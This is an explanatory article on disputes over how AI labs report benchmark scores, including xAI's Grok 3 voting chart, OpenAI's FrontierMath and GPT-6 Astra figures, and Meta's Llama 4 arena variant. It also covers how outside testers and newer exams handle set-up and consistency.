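None of the three testers lists a score for Grok 3 (Think), the model with the tallest bar. Vals AI gives 58.8% for a model it calls "Grok 3". Epoch AI gives 56% on the practice exams for an xAI model dated 9 April 2025, probably the same model. Both scores are far below 77.3% and much closer to the 52.2% that xAI reported on AIME 2024 with reasoning turned off, so the testers were probably running Grok 3 in that mode. These groups have therefore not checked either the 77.3% or the 93.3% in xAI's chart.

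The tests of Grok 3 mini probably didn't use the version in the launch chart either. xAI wrote in February that both models were still in training, and outsiders had to wait for the API. Epoch describes the version it tested as a beta release and dates the model to June 2025. A later version could have scored higher because of further training or because its training data included the exam problems. The close match between 81.7% and 82% suggests that neither made much difference on AIME 2025.

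Contamination is a bigger concern for AIME 2024, which both companies also used in their charts. Because the 2024 exam might have been easier, Balunovic and colleagues compared the models with human contestants. If a score put a person at the same rank in both years, it should mean about the same for a model. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected from this comparison. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest.

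AIME 2025 was less contaminated, but Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems similar to eight of its 30, five from the first exam and three from the second. Even o3-mini, released before the exams, could have been trained on some of these similar problems. The eight exam problems were mostly easier ones, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the overlap didn't affect the overall results.

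## How companies have reported such scores since

### OpenAI's next launch

On 16 April 2025, eight weeks after the dispute, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 at pass@1 and 100% at consensus@8, a majority vote over eight answers. It reported that o3 scored 98.4% and 100% on the same two measures. Both models could write and run Python programs while answering, and OpenAI warned that the results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access".

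That warning was needed because a computer makes some AIME problems much easier. Problem 15 on the first paper is to count the triples of whole numbers up to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. Solving it by hand takes a long argument with many cases, but a short program can count the triples directly.

OpenAI also reported that it set the models to high reasoning effort, averaged scores on one tool-use test over five runs, and excluded 23 problems from a programming test because its own systems couldn't run them. It plotted AIME and GPQA scores against cost, but only for its own models. In the tool-use chart, a shaded bar meant that OpenAI had used a different model to play the customer, so a reader who had learned in February that shading meant voting would have misread it.

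OpenAI later added dated notes to the announcement when it changed results on three of the tests. These labels were more detailed than xAI's in February. But OpenAI had already published single-attempt and majority-vote scores side by side for o1 in 2024, so the timing alone is no reason to think the dispute changed how it reports scores.

### Grok 4 Heavy and the meaning of one attempt

xAI announced Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, together with a more powerful version called Grok 4 Heavy for subscribers paying $300 a month. Heavy runs several copies of the model on a question at the same time and compares their outputs before it answers. In *Grok 4* (2025), xAI called this "parallel test-time compute".

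xAI used the 64-answer vote only to test Grok 3, and someone who typed the same problem into Grok 3 got one answer. A Heavy subscriber asks once and gets the product of several attempts, so for that person a pass@1 score is an honest description of the service. For someone comparing models, the same score is closer to Grok 3's vote than to o3-mini-high's single attempts. The label "pass@1" can't settle this, and a reader also needs to know how many agents ran and what they cost. The text of xAI's announcement gives neither figure, though a picture of the product shows three agents with about ten minutes of work left.

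Grok 4 Heavy does more than take a vote among its agents. In an assessment of Grok 4 that xAI paid for, Epoch AI guessed that one agent with the right answer might be enough for Heavy to reject the others' wrong answers. That would help on problems where most attempts make the same mistake, because a vote would pick the wrong answer.

Using several agents wouldn't help when none of them finds the answer. Epoch tested the standard Grok 4 on problem 15 in 100 runs, without Python, and got two right answers. At that rate, 64 attempts would have about a 73% chance of including at least one right answer, and ten attempts about an 18% chance. One or two right answers out of 64 would almost certainly lose a vote.

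xAI's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, show how much the set-up mattered. The second and third figures below come from Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*, and the first from The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model*.

| Set-up | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, no tools | 25.4 | |
| Grok 4 with tools | 38.6 | 13.2 |
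| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | 44.4 | 5.8 |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools, text-only questions | 50.7 | 6.3 |

Leaving out the questions with images raised the score slightly more than running several agents did. xAI labelled the 50.7% as a text-only result, but it also called Heavy the first model to score 50% on the exam, without that qualification. Without tools, the standard Grok 4 led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.8 points. The day after the launch, Willison (2025) wrote in *Grok 4* that it wasn't clear whether the published results were for Grok 4 or Heavy.

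### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check the standard model but had trouble checking Heavy, because it had no API and the version on xAI's website searched the web so readily that it often found published solutions to Epoch's problems. As a rough substitute for Heavy, xAI suggested running the standard model several times and looking at the best solution.

Epoch found xAI's AIME and HMMT scores for Grok 4 statistically indistinguishable from MathArena's. It still called some of the launch charts misleading because they included scores achieved with Python on two contests in which students work by hand. OpenAI had also reported scores with Python in April, but it included a warning.

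Epoch's other complaint was about the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where contestants write proofs. xAI marked Heavy's proofs itself and reported a score of 61.9%, or 26 of 42 points. Epoch would have preferred outside graders who didn't know which model had written each proof, but acknowledged that no company met that standard at the time.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the standard Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles on which OpenAI had previewed o3. The 15.9% that xAI advertised came from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard, according to Future Timeline (2025). ARC Prize also published the cost of each result, so readers could weigh score against cost, which the Grok 3 chart did not allow. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that Grok 4 scored about 16%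 at $2 to $4 per puzzle, while OpenAI's later GPT-5 scored 9.9% at $0.73. Grok 4 scored higher but cost roughly three to five times as much per puzzle.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI faced a similar argument over its own scores in the same months. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, that Epoch AI created. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25%, at a time when Epoch put earlier models below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). For o3-mini at high effort with Python, OpenAI reported more than 32% on the first attempt. Epoch's own tests gave much lower results:

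| Model | OpenAI's higher figure | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | just over 25% | about 10% |
| o3-mini-high | over 32% | 11% |

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher scores by using more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) or a different subset of the problems. Epoch's Glazer commented, "We don't actually know what the higher scores mean", and listed majority voting as one possibility. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get such results from o3-mini.

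OpenAI had a partial defence. Its December results also included a lower score for o3 that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, and that its scores might differ from the December version's, according to Candid.Technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize also found the released o3 did significantly worse on its puzzles than the preview.

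OpenAI disclosed less about the o3 preview's FrontierMath result than xAI did about the Grok 3 chart. xAI named its method within two days, and anyone with enough access to Grok 3 could have repeated the vote. Four months after the o3 preview, the organisation that wrote FrontierMath was still guessing how OpenAI had got its result.

OpenAI had also paid for 300 of the test's problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, as Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. That doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but it gave outsiders another reason to want an independent score.

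### Meta's Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta promoted a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to Galaxus, this put Maverick in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an experimental version tuned for conversation earned that rating, and people could only download a different version.

Meta replied that it experimented with many variants, and the name on the leaderboard did include the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the leaderboard gave no indication that the downloadable model might perform differently. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

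LM Arena, which runs the test, told users that Meta had misread its policy. It then apologised, changed its rules in direct response to the dispute, and tested the ordinary version. That version ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Feedbagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

By September 2026, companies were reporting results on much harder tests, and readers still had trouble finding out how each score had come about. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several numbers had changed after OpenAI first published it. These included scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

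| | First copy, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |

Astra's lead over Fable on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6 in about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few points between runs and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Some of the changes helped its rival, such as the rise in Fable's score on a healthcare test from 56.6% to 58.1%.

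OpenAI included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." This is looser than the April 2025 rule, which used a single high setting. If scores vary by a few points from run toran, choosing the best score from several effort settings will also tend to choose the luckiest run. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

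OpenAI put caveats on individual results in footnotes, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying system card didn't always explain the tests properly. It didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

The closest parallel to the Grok 3 chart was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and controls what information it retains. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while an alternative called the provider adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The higher score cost $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

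OpenAI used the 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement. Its figures set this beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In a forum thread that kibae started about the launch, a user called intenex called the comparison extremely misleading and quoted a note in the scorecard itself, which estimated that Sol would score about 30% with Astra's harness. If the 7.8% came from the standard harness, as the complaint implies, the comparisons work out like this:

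| Comparison on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with the standard harness | 62.7 | 7.8 | 54.9 |
| Both with the adapter | 99.9 | about 30 | about 70 |
| OpenAI's comparison | 99.9 | 7.8 | 92.1 |

As in xAI's chart, the promoted model had the more favourable set-up. But Astra leads by a wide margin either way, whereas Grok 3 fell behind o3-mini-high when both were scored on a single attempt. Readers also got the second number sooner than they had with Grok 3. On launch day, the trade journalist Buntz (2026) put the 62.7% in a headline and mentioned the near-perfect score after it.

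### Scores from outside testers

Some of the clearest labels now come from organisations that test other companies' models. ARC Prize announced a programme of verified scores in November 2025. Its review of that year's results, published in December, listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with 37.6% at $2.20 per task.

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one index and prints each model's effort setting beside its name. In the October 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 (max) scored 58, GPT-6 Astra (max) 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (high) 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also publishes its prompts, its marking methods and the cost of its tests. Running GPT-6 Astra through an earlier version of the index cost $3,013.30, according to its page on the model. Giving o3-mini-high the same majority vote as Grok 3 in 2025 would have cost about $123, so checking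 a company's claims can now cost much more.

Companies use these outside scores in their publicity. In August 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.6 by reposting a result from Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks, in which Grok 4.6 (high) and Claude Opus 5 (max) tied at 59. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reproduced the post. The two models ran at different settings, but this time the settings were labeled beside the scores.

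Epoch suggested in 2025 that a company marking its own model's proofs should release its marking scheme beforehand and the model's solutions and scores afterwards. After the Astra launch, Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies revising a score should report what had changed in the test.

### After AIME 2025

AIME 2025 can no longer separate the best models. Beebom reported a perfect score for Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, and by October 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved the exam to the "Legacy Evaluations" part of its testing guide. FrontierMath can no longer separate the best models either. They scored around 90% or higher by the summer of 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics.

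*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated attempts to credit models for being right every time, whereas a majority vote can give credit despite some wrong answers. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to succeed consistently across both repeated attempts and variants.

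The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small error rates add up under this kind of scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

The difference from voting is even larger for an erratic model. A model that answers a question correctly only 40% of the time can still get it right in a 64-answer vote, but it gets four in a row right less than 3% of the time. Grok 3's 16-point gain from voting in February 2025 partly reflected the same inconsistency. xAI's chart showed the gain as extra height on the bar, while Kelly and colleagues would have counted the inconsistency as a weakness.

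Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. The exam also tests some abilities much harder than others. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.
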